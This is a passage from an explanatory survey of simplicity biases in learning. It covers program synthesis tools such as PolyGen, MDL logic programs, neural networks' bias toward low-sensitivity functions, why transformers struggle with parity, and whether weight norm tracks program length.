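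Hybrid enumeration would solve the four-bit problem with no further counterexamples. The language with only ⊕ has five building blocks, and the one with "or" has six. In both languages, no formula shorter than seven symbols fits the seven examples. A seven-symbol formula has a score of 5⁷ = 78,125 in the smaller language and 6⁷ = 279,936 in the larger, so the search reaches parity before the misleading formula. On tasks from a 2018 competition, adding hybrid enumeration to LoopInvGen cut the total time from 2,191 seconds to 429 and raised the number solved from 115 to 117, including two tasks that no competitor had solved.

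In programming by examples there is usually no checker, and the user's examples are the whole specification. Padhi and colleagues say that their definition of overfitting does not apply there, since any program that fits the examples meets the specification. But the problem is worse for the user, because the system returns a misleading formula as its answer when a checker would have rejected it and started another round. The same remedy, searching through gradually richer grammars, still seems to help. Padhi and colleagues cite work by Jeevana Priya Inala and Rishabh Singh in which it greatly reduced the number of examples needed to find a program that generalised.

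### Short pieces and long programs

Some tools build a program from short pieces without keeping the whole program short. They find expressions that are each correct on some of the examples, then find conditions that decide which expression to use. *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong in Eusolver, one of the five tools Padhi and colleagues tested.

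Suppose the intended rule is x + 1, the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and the language includes the constants 2 to *n* + 1. Eusolver tries expressions in order of size. Every constant is smaller than x + 1, and some constant gives the right output for each example, so Eusolver covers every example with constants and stops before reaching x + 1. It returns a series of conditions such as "if x is 1, return 2", which amounts to a lookup table.

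Ji and colleagues use a standard from learning theory that rules out this behaviour. With high probability, the size of the program a learner returns must be at most

c · (size of the intended program)^α · n^β,

where *n* is the number of examples, α is at least 1 and β is less than 1. (The constant *c* depends on how high the probability must be.) A lookup table fails the test because its size grows in proportion to *n*. Returning the smallest consistent program passes, and choosing a consistent program at random does not. A learner that passes needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the intended program.

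The standard lets a tool return a program somewhat larger than the smallest, which is useful because finding the smallest is often too slow. Ji and colleagues' tool, PolyGen, limits the number of expressions as well as the size of each, and raises the limit only when it finds no solution. On 100 integer-arithmetic tasks, PolyGen needed almost as few examples as a tool that always returns the smallest program, and solved roughly ten times as many tasks. For one problem, finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, Eusolver needed 393 examples and PolyGen needed 10.

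PolyGen also solved 43% more tasks than one of its two main competitors and 80% more than the other. One of the two, Euphony, guides its search with learned probabilities. Ji and colleagues argue that learned guidance is less effective for arithmetic because it is harder to infer the intended program from numbers than from text.

### Logic programs and wrong examples

All these methods require the program to fit every example. Inductive logic programming, which learns sets of logical rules, can instead allow exceptions. The learner receives positive examples, which the rules should accept, negative examples, which they should reject, and background facts that the rules can use. *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) describes how the minimum description length principle applies here. In its simplest form, the cost is

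size of the rules + positives rejected + negatives accepted.

The learner keeps a shortcut rule until the shortcut's errors outweigh the extra size of the intended rule, as with the listed exceptions in the previous section.

In *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024) developed a search that optimises this kind of balance between size and accuracy, including for recursive programs. It first finds small programs that each account for some of the examples, then looks for the best combination of them. In tests that included drug design and game playing, it could predict new cases more accurately than existing methods and coped with moderate numbers of wrong examples.

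The cost gives poor results when all the examples are positive. Given only 1000, 1110 and 1011, a rule that accepts every string makes no errors and is as short as a rule can be. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) replaces the simple sum with the exact length of a message that conveys the examples using the rules. This penalises a rule for accepting more than it needs to, so the method can learn from positive examples alone. The paper reports that this method outperforms that of Hocquette and colleagues.

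## Which functions do neural networks learn most readily?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Each setting of the weights gives one function, but many settings can give the same one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis called this relationship between weights and functions the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Randomly drawn weights produce some functions far more often than others.

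A network with two weights is small enough to analyse by hand. Suppose it takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero. We draw w₁ and w₂ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

| Function | Outputs for 00, 10, 01, 11 | Weights that give it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | both positive | 1/4 |
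| x₁ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| x₁ and not x₂ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |

Of the eight functions of two bits that give 0 for 00, two each have a probability of 1/4, twice what they would have if all eight were equally common, and two never appear. Parity is one of the two that never appear, because it would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive.

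Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same experiment with a network that takes seven-bit strings as input, drawing up to ten billion settings of its weights. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions of seven bits, and the network can express almost all of them. The *r*th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared about 1% of the time. No sample could show whether this pattern continues down to the rarest functions, but if it does, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

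The common functions were all simple. To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues listed each function's outputs in order and calculated the list's Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression that counts distinct patterns. On four-bit strings, the list for the first bit is 0000000011111111 and the list for parity is 0110100110010110. They argue that a function's probability is at most 2^(−aK + b), where K is its complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network. This bound resembles Solomonoff's prior, but it is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

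### Ordered and chaotic networks

These random draws don't show that the preference for simple functions makes trained networks generalise. A better test is to change the preference and see whether generalisation changes too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using ten-layer networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. They changed the preference by drawing the initial weights from a bell curve and varying its standard deviation, σ, from 1 to 8.

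With σ = 1, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs remain similar as they pass through the layers. Larger values put it in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that with infinite depth and very large σ, every function is equally likely, so the network has no inductive bias.

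Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings until they got every training answer right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training strings, and a learner that picks among them at random gets half the test strings wrong on average. The σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 networks when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

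The σ = 8 networks still favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this preference does not outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so if each function's probability halves at the same rate, every level of complexity has the same total probability. This is close to what happens at σ = 1. If the probability instead fell by only a factor of √2 per bit, the functions with 40 bits of complexity would be 1,024 times as likely, in total, as those with 20 bits.

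Mingard and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities before training predict the result of training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending up with a function *f* after *m* random examples should be roughly proportional to

P(f) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

P(f) is the prior, the probability that random weights produce *f*. The second factor, the likelihood, is the chance that a function with error ε fits all *m* examples. Suppose a shortcut rule is wrong on a quarter of inputs, but random weights produce it 2²⁰ times as often as the intended rule. The shortcut is about 10,000 times as probable as the intended rule after 16 examples, but about a hundredth as probable after 64.

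There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level, they multiplied the total prior by the average likelihood of the five functions closest to the target. They compared the results with 1,000 networks trained by a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. The calculation reproduced the main features of the trained networks' complexity for both σ = 1 and σ = 8, and for several targets and training-set sizes. Using one or fifty functions per level instead of five made little difference. The calculation predicts the complexity of the learned function, but not which function of that complexity a network will learn.

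Raising σ also made networks worse at classifying new images from two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. These networks were too large for the same calculation, so the only evidence for them is that the pattern looks similar.

### Sensitivity, frequency and entropy

Besides Lempel–Ziv complexity, sensitivity to single-bit changes can also describe what networks favour. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used this measure to compare transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state.

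When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew weights uniformly from a wide range, most transformers computed functions with far lower sensitivity than a typical function. The functions LSTMs computed had a sensitivity between the two. With the smaller initial weights people use in practice, both kinds of network computed functions with low sensitivity, and it was lower for transformers.

The difference persisted when Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random answers. Sensitivity rose gradually during training, and transformers that fitted every answer ended with lower sensitivity than LSTMs that did the same. They did not find this difference after training the networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones on two collections of reviews.

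A preference for low sensitivity is closely related to a preference for low frequency. If we write bits as +1 and −1, parity is the product of all the bits, and any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities of different subsets. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The number of bits in a term corresponds to its frequency. A function's sensitivity is the sum of its terms' bit counts, each multiplied by the square of the term's weight. For the majority vote, this gives ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¾ = 1.5. On four-bit strings, the function that returns the first bit is a single one-bit term and parity is a single four-bit term, so their sensitivities are 1 and 4. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, note that the bias towards low sensitivity can therefore be seen as a counterpart of the bias towards low frequencies found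 in other networks.

Networks also favour functions with low entropy, which here means that their outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1. In the two-weight network above, the functions with exactly k ones among their outputs have a total probability of 1/4 for each k from 0 to 3. If all eight functions were equally likely, these totals would be 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The preprint describes a proof that, in a network with one unit and no constant term, every possible number of ones is equally likely, whatever the number of input bits. Since most functions have nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones, this makes lopsided functions much more likely than they would be if every function were equally likely.

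These measures usually agree, but not always. The preprint reports that the five-bit function whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times never appeared in 100 million random draws, although its Lempel–Ziv complexity is low. The function returns 1 when the last two bits are equal, which is the opposite of their parity. Its sensitivity is 2, slightly below the 2.5 of a typical five-bit function, so low sensitivity doesn't make it common either. The networks did not learn it well from 16 of the 32 possible strings, but they could learn another simple function, which copies the fourth bit.

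### Why parity is hard for transformers

Parity is the clearest case of a function with a short program but high sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. The transformers struggled even to fit the training answers for parity, while the LSTMs learned it easily and got new strings right.

The results reversed when the answer was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, which has a sensitivity of 4 instead of 40. Transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted the training strings perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. Transformers also learned the rule when 10% of the training answers were wrong. At first they matched about 90% of the training answers and got every new string right, so they had not memorised the wrong answers. Some began to memorise them when training continued.

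Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity alone doesn't explain why transformers succeed here or why LSTMs fail. On strings of up to 20 bits, both architectures learned both kinds of parity.

Transformers can express parity, but they have difficulty learning it. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer that computes parity, but they could not get training to find such a solution. Their transformer uses soft attention, as practical transformers do, which means each attention unit takes a weighted average over many positions. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity at all lengths if each attention unit reads from only one position.

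Hahn and Rofin explain why. Changing one bit typically changes an average over *n* positions by about 1/n. To compute parity, the network must magnify this difference enough to reverse the output. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, can do this, but the magnification or the weights must grow with the length of the string. Small changes to the weights then have large effects on the output.

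They measure this fragility by its sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights shift slightly in a random direction. For a sufficiently wide transformer whose outputs are +1 or −1, they prove that on very long strings the sharpness is at least about

sensitivity / n.

The fraction of input bits that change the output when flipped, averaged over strings of length n, is 1 for parity and 1/n for the function that returns the first bit. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated, surrounded by settings that compute other, usually less sensitive functions. A transformer that has learned parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones for the same reason, since even a slight deviation from the exact solution causes errors once the string is long enough.

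In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for the first bit and majority vote it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of a random function of ten-bit strings. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, and least sensitive when trained on the fewest examples. Their proof covers only very long strings and transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and it describes the solutions available to training rather than the path training takes.

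A preference for low sensitivity can also be a disadvantage when the inputs are unreliable. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) tested whether networks could learn Boolean functions from strings with some incorrect input bits. Transformers learned only some of the functions, and LSTMs generally failed. The paper argues that the low-sensitivity bias prevents transformers from learning functions that a network that prefers high sensitivity might learn.

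### Intermediate steps and recurrent networks

Writing out intermediate results removes most of the difficulty. A transformer can compute the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, using

tᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ₋₁.

Each step depends on only two bits, the new one and the previous result, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to produce these steps, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, including multiplication and finding a median. Intermediate steps should help with these for the same reason.

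An LSTM computes parity in a similar way but without writing anything down, because its internal state can act as a switch that flips at each 1. Some newer recurrent networks, such as Mamba, update their state by a simpler multiplication. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the usual versions can't track parity over arbitrarily long strings because they multiply only by positive numbers. Allowing negative numbers removes this obstacle, since multiplying the state by −1 at each 1 records the parity in the state's sign.

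### A prediction for the six strings

Of the 1,024 functions consistent with the six examples on four-bit strings, first bit is the least sensitive, with a sensitivity of 1, and parity is the most sensitive, with 4. The results above therefore suggest that a transformer or an ordinary fully connected network trained on these examples would usually behave much more like first bit than like parity, and answer 0 for 0100.

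We can also see this from the neighbours of 0100, the four strings that differ from it in one bit. Two of them, 0000 and 0101, are among the examples, and both have the output 0. A function with low sensitivity usually gives neighbouring strings the same output, so it will probably give 0 for 0100 as well. Parity always gives neighbouring strings different outputs, so it gives 1.

In the closest measured case, reported in the preprint, networks trained on 16 of the 32 five-bit strings did worse than chance on the rest when the target was parity, as would be expected of a network that copies the answers of neighbouring strings. But networks trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit strings did learn parity. The bias matters most when many functions fit the examples, and enough examples can overcome it.

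This is still a prediction, because most of the evidence comes from longer strings and many more examples. Hahn and Rofin's theorem guarantees nothing for four-bit strings. An LSTM's behaviour is also harder to predict, since it has a weaker bias towards low sensitivity and learns parity easily.

### Architecture or gradient descent?

Networks with randomly drawn weights have had no training, so their bias towards certain functions must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Researchers disagree about how much this bias explains why trained networks generalise. "Guess and check" tests this directly by drawing random weights until a setting fits the examples. If the resulting network generalises as well as one trained by gradient descent, the main advantage of gradient descent is that it finds a fitting network faster.

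*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) supports this view. For several standard networks and datasets, it compares how often SGD finds each function with how often randomly sampled weights would produce that function, given that they fit the data. The two probabilities were closely correlated, and the paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias. Guess and check is far too slow for such networks, so the probability under random sampling is an estimate based on the mathematics of very wide networks.

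Direct comparisons of guess and check with gradient descent, on networks small enough for guess and check, have given conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks widened. Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and widening the network helped only gradient descent.

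Alexander and colleagues studied a simpler problem, in which a network must reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The table has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others. For a class of networks that includes those with tanh units, they prove that guess and check generalises worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well on this problem, so its advantage over guess and check here is clearly not just speed. But for networks with linear units, guess and check generalises better as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect.

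Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. They consider weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the examples. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* can compute the target function, and the learner uses a larger one of width *W* and depth *D*. With *n* examples, the error is then at most about

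w · d · W · D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The large network can contain the small one in a great many ways, so the settings that compute the target function, or something very close to it, fill a large share of the space. The result still holds in a weaker form when some of the training answers are wrong.

This doesn't contradict the result of Alexander and colleagues on width. Doubling *W* doubles the number of examples that Madhow and Wang's formula requires, so if *W* grows while *n* stays the same, the guarantee eventually becomes useless. It is still much better than one might expect from the number of weights, which roughly quadruples when the width doubles.

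The experiments with σ support the architectural explanation, but they can't separate the two causes completely, because changing σ also changes where gradient descent starts. The explanations also overlap for parity. Hahn and Rofin's argument implies that highly sensitive functions take up little of the space of possible weights, so random draws rarely find them. These functions also have sharp solutions, and gradient descent tends to find flatter ones. Both random sampling and gradient descent would therefore be unlikely to find parity on long strings.

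The evidence that architecture and initial weights determine most of the preference is strong for small Boolean functions, but weaker for very wide networks and for large models that learn useful internal features during training. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and accept that SGD may matter more for the second question. They cite work in which training on smaller batches of examples improved accuracy by up to 5%.

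### Same training score, different function

The probabilities in this section describe many training runs. A single run gives one function, which depends partly on its seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues' 1,000 networks all fitted their 64 training strings perfectly, but they computed many different functions and made different numbers of errors on the other 64. The most common function was usually simpler than the target at σ = 1, while the learned functions were usually more complex at σ = 8.

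In the main experiment, each network had its own random set of training strings, which could explain some of this variation. The preprint therefore includes a repeat of the experiment that used the same 64 strings for every run. The networks still differed in the complexity of their functions and in their errors on new strings, although their training scores were identical.

The same variation is likely with the six strings. Changing any one of the first-bit rule's ten unseen outputs gives a different function that still fits all six examples, with a sensitivity of 1.25 instead of 1. Many other functions also fit. The first-bit rule could therefore be the most common result of training even if only a minority of seeds produce it.

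## Does a small weight norm amount to a short program?

In the grokking experiments, weight norm worked much like program length, and networks usually ended up using the circuit that needed a smaller norm. Recent evidence on whether this holds more widely is mixed. Musat proved that, for one kind of transformer, the smallest norm that can compute a function depends on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program. But Abudy and colleagues found that penalties on the size of the weights moved networks away from short, perfect solutions. Both results can be right because the theorem's conditions differ from those of ordinary training, most importantly in how finely the weights can vary.

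### A theorem about looped transformers

Musat's theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of weights repeatedly. Their working memory grows by one position at each step, so they can run for as long as a computation needs, like a general-purpose computer. Every weight is an integer multiple of a fixed number δ. If δ is 0.5, a weight can be 0, 0.5 or −1, but not 0.3.

Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights, divided by δ², of any such network that computes the function *f*. As the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) grows,

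N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The sum of squared weights is the quantity that weight decay usually penalises. (The theorem also covers other powers of the weights.)

Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the total. A network with a small norm therefore has few non-zero weights, and most of its information lies in where they are. A non-zero weight in a 1,000 × 1,000 table has a million possible positions, so specifying its position takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, bits, which is why the formula contains a logarithm.

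To show that a small norm implies a short program, Musat converts a network into a program:

1. Remove every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weights. A network with a total of N then has at most about N neurons.
2. Write down the position of each non-zero weight, which takes about log₂ N bits. The values of the weights take a number of bits proportional to N.
3. Add a program of fixed length that can simulate any network of this kind.

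The result has about N log₂ N bits, plus a smaller term. The shortest program for *f* can't be longer than this, so N must be at least about K / log₂ K.

For the other direction, Musat converts a program of *n* bits into a network:

1. Store the program as a pattern of zeros and δs in a square table of weights.
2. Add a circuit that steps through the table and reads one entry at a time. The number of weights in this circuit is proportional to the side of the table, so it is small compared with the table's area.
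3. Use a fixed set of further weights to simulate a universal computer that runs the stored program.

With a table of side n/(log₂ n)², about n/log₂ n non-zero entries are enough for very long programs, and the other weights become negligible.

The theorem leads to a version of the Occam bound. If a network of this kind fits *m* random examples, its error is probably at most about (N log₂ N)/m, plus smaller terms, however many weights it has. A large network can therefore have a low error bound if its norm is small.

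The link with program length holds only for the network with the smallest norm. Musat also considered looped networks of increasing size, with weights drawn independently from the same distribution. As the networks grow, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces output. Random weights in these networks therefore have no simple connection to Solomonoff's prior.

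### Networks that start out perfect

To test penalties, Abudy and colleagues took six artificial languages and, for each, a recurrent network that gives every possible next symbol exactly the right probability. They built two of these networks by hand and took the others from earlier searches. Starting from each network, they searched for one with a lower total of training loss and penalty. With a suitable penalty, the search should end with a network at least as good as the one it started from.

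The search was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with lower totals. In one experiment it could change any part of a network, including its units and connections, and in another only the weights and biases (constants added to a unit's input).

Abudy and colleagues compared description length with two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute sizes) and L2 (the sum of their squares). Their description length covers the network's structure and its weights, with each weight written as a fraction. As a result, 0.1, which is 1/10, has a shorter description than the smaller number 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000.

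The table shows how far each final network's loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum. (A slightly negative figure is possible because the test set is finite.)

| Language | Example | Description length, any change | L2, any change | Description length, weights only | L2, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | aaabbb | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | aaabbbccc | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
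| One kind of bracket |() | 0.1% | 10.7% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Two kinds of bracket |[] | 2.0% | 21.3% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Nested sums | ((1+1)+(1+1)) | −0.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Toy English | dogs think that dogs sleep | 2.0% | 21.0% | 0.8% | 39.3% |

When the search could change anything, L1 did better than L2 on every language but worse than description length. On aⁿbⁿ, L2 did badly only when the search could add units and connections. With a fixed structure, L2 matched description length on the two simplest languages, but not on the harder ones.

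The exact sizes of the larger gaps mean little. In all six languages, the L2 network from the unrestricted search assigned zero probability to some symbol that can occur, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with one ten-billionth, a loss of about 33 bits, and a different replacement would give different percentages. The listed settings also include only one random seed. But a network that rules out a valid string has not learned the language, so none of these six networks learned theirs.

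Penalising description length did not always keep the perfect network either. For two kinds of bracket, the unrestricted search replaced the 579-bit perfect network with a 327-bit one that was slightly wrong. This shortened the network by 252 bits and added only about 9 bits of training loss. With roughly 30 times as much training data, the added loss would outweigh the saving. The penalty also shortened both hand-built networks by more than half, although the shortened network for toy English gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur.

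### Can both results be right?

Musat's theorem depends on the fixed step between weights. If weights can take any value, a small weight can hold a lot of information. The sixteen outputs of parity on four-bit strings, written as binary digits after the point, give 0.0110100110010110, which is about 0.41245 in decimal. A single weight with that value can therefore store the whole lookup table. A weight of exactly 1 has a larger L1 or L2 penalty, even though it stores almost nothing. As Abudy and colleagues point out, one weight could in principle encode an entire training set.

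Of their two networks for aⁿbⁿ, the one with the smaller norm has the longer description. The perfect network has a sum of squares of 15.00 and takes 139 bits to write down. The L2 search produced a network with a sum of 2.92 that takes 600 bits. The theorem allows parameters to be restricted to whole numbers, in which case a sum below 3 would leave at most two of them non-zero. The L2 network depends on fractions, which that restriction rules out.

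A stronger L2 penalty would not have made the search keep the perfect network. The L2 network has both a lower training loss and a smaller norm, so its total is lower at any strength. The same is true for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, nested sums and toy English. However, the theorem concerns the smallest norm that can compute a function, and other weights might compute the right function with a smaller norm. If that norm were much smaller, the result could reverse, but none of the searches found such a network. The weights-only search found a nearly perfect network for aⁿbⁿ with a sum of 4.38, but this is above the L2 network's 2.92, and its training loss is also higher.

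Musat's rule for setting the strength is that each unit of N should add about log₂ C bits to the penalty, where C is the lowest possible total of program length and unexplained data. The perfect aⁿbⁿ network and its unexplained data take 139 + 1,532 = 1,671 bits, so with whole-number weights the rule gives about 10.7 bits per unit. That makes the perfect network's penalty about 161 bits, close to its actual length of 139. The rule holds only in the limit of very complex tasks, so this agreement may be a coincidence. At the same rate, the L2 network's penalty would be 31 bits, about a twentieth of its actual length.

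Penalty strength may matter more in a third experiment, where Abudy and colleagues used gradient descent on three of the languages. They could not include description length because it does not change smoothly with the weights. The test gaps started between 0.0% and 0.8%. They rose to between 0.3% and 4.4% with L2 at a strength of 1, but only to between 0.1% and 1.0% with no penalty. In two of the three languages, the L2 network also fit its training data worse than at the start. A penalty that prevents overfitting can have this effect if it is too strong, so a weaker one might have done less damage.

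The theorem also concerns much larger programs. The table sizes in Musat's construction make sense only for programs of more than 65,536 bits, while the six perfect networks take between 113 and 967 bits. Even for a program of about a million bits, the construction puts about 387,000 non-zero entries in the table, while K / log₂ K gives only 52,000. Other table sizes could reduce the number of entries, but the formula is a poor guide at that scale. It can't rank first bit and parity, whose programs are only a few characters long.

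Computers store the weights of most networks in a fixed number of bits, so the weights have fixed precision. But the smallest non-zero weight is usually tiny compared with a typical weight, so the norm depends far more on the sizes of the weights than on how many are non-zero. Ordinary training is therefore closer to the conditions Abudy and colleagues studied. The theorem is more relevant to networks whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, because their sum of squares equals the number of non-zero weights. Musat notes that researchers have trained large language models with such weights. Even for these networks, the theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not find.

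### Circuits and logical formulas

The link between norm and program length also requires a looped network, which can reuse its weights for any number of steps. A short program that runs for a long time can therefore still have a small norm. In a network that passes its input through each layer once, every step needs its own weights, so the norm is more naturally compared with circuit size.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) makes this comparison for residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running signal. It uses a measure called R rather than ordinary weight decay. The simplest form of R sums each weight's absolute size multiplied by its influence on the output, so a weight that barely affects the output adds almost nothing, even if it is large. An informal argument suggests that about (R/ε)² connections are enough to reproduce the network's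 output with an error of ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whatever the size of the original network. The proof uses a more complicated version of R.

Jacot proves that a small R implies a small circuit, and that a small circuit for a sufficiently smooth function implies a small R. But the two bounds do not match, because converting a circuit into a network and back can square its size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R might lead to one with a million. R also penalises sudden jumps, even though a step function needs very few gates.

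The result applies to functions that are hard to approximate, whose circuits grow faster than 1/ε² as the allowed error ε shrinks. Jacot proves that the sum of two such functions is never much harder to compute than the functions themselves. This suggests that gradual optimisation might find small circuits. No known method for this problem is much better than trying every circuit. Jacot does not prove that gradient descent succeeds, and leaves this to future work.

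Musat cites a proof by Mingard and colleagues that, for two-layer networks whose weights can take only three values, a network's complexity corresponds to the size of a formula in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula joins groups of "and" conditions with "or". A rule that outputs the first bit needs one group with one variable. Parity on four-bit strings needs eight groups of four variables, because each group can cover only one of the eight strings with an odd number of 1s. On 20-bit strings, parity needs 524,288 groups, although a circuit can compute it with 19 gates.

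The choice of architecture therefore plays the same role as the choice of programming language. Parity is simple for a looped network or a deep circuit but extremely complex for a formula of this kind, so a penalty on the weights can favour different rules in different networks.

### A penalty that gradient descent can use

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) penalise description length directly. The ideal total is the length of the shortest program plus the data it leaves unexplained. They prove that, for some penalties, a transformer's lowest possible total comes within a constant of this ideal as its time and memory increase. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the constant may be large compared with the data in a small problem.

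The version they tested changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it. Weights add little to the description length if they cluster tightly around a few shared values or if their exact values don't matter. All layers share the same weights, as in Musat's looped networks. Otherwise, the description would get longer with every extra step the network could run.

Shaw and colleagues used parity to separate the choice of penalty from the difficulty of finding a good solution. They trained transformers from random weights and also compiled a hand-written parity program into weights. The table's last column gives accuracy on strings longer than those in training.

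| Starting weights | Penalty | Bits for the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-written program | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written solution was more than 3,000 times shorter than the one training found, by the measure that training was meant to minimise. The penalty favoured the general rule, but gradient descent did not reach it. Shaw and colleagues found a possible reason in a simpler test, in which a small network had to copy its input. The shared values merged into one broad cluster, while the hand-made solution had several narrow ones.

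Abudy and colleagues argue that networks fail to learn exact rules because training minimises the wrong quantity. Their experiments support this for L1 and L2, since the searches using them started at a perfect solution and moved away from it. The parity experiment shows that minimising the right quantity may not be enough, because the search can fail to find the general rule even when that rule has by far the lowest total.

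### Is deep learning a form of program synthesis?

Some researchers propose that deep learning succeeds because it is a form of program synthesis. On this view, training finds simple programs made of reusable parts, much as Solomonoff's method would, but with a practical amount of computation.

The best evidence comes from networks whose workings researchers have traced. One is the network that learned modular addition by adding angles. Another is the image classifier InceptionV1, in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a car detector that combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Networks can also memorise images with random labels, yet the same networks generalise when the labels are real. We would expect this from a learner that uses a simple program when one exists and a lookup table when none does.

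This evidence shows that some networks contain program-like mechanisms, but researchers have explained very few networks this completely. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that the programs in other networks may be organised in ways current methods can't detect. This is possible, but such a reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

One objection is that the hypothesis is trivial, because every network is already a program, and all networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights. The usual reply is that many weights may have no effect, so the program a network carries out can be much smaller than the network. But nobody has defined this effective program precisely. We can gradually adjust one network's weights until it becomes another network, with no obvious point where the first program becomes the second.

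A more serious objection is that gradient descent can't find some short programs. Cryptographers have designed functions that use a short secret key to produce outputs that look random to any efficient algorithm. A program for such a function might take a few thousand bits, so Solomonoff's method would lose at most that many bits in learning to predict it. But gradient descent can't learn it from examples with a realistic amount of computation, unless the cryptography is broken. By Musat's theorem, some looped network computes the function with a fairly small norm, so no practical training method can always find the network with the smallest norm.

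Parity causes a milder version of this problem. A rule that uses only three of the four bits gets half of the sixteen strings right, whichever three it uses. A learner that builds its program piece by piece therefore gets no sign of progress until it uses all four bits. In the modular addition network, by contrast, each added rotation frequency can make the correct answer stand out more.

The choice of architecture can make a large difference, and so can adding rotated and cropped copies of the training images. We would expect both to matter little if networks had a universal preference for short programs. These effects are less surprising if each architecture acts as a different programming language.

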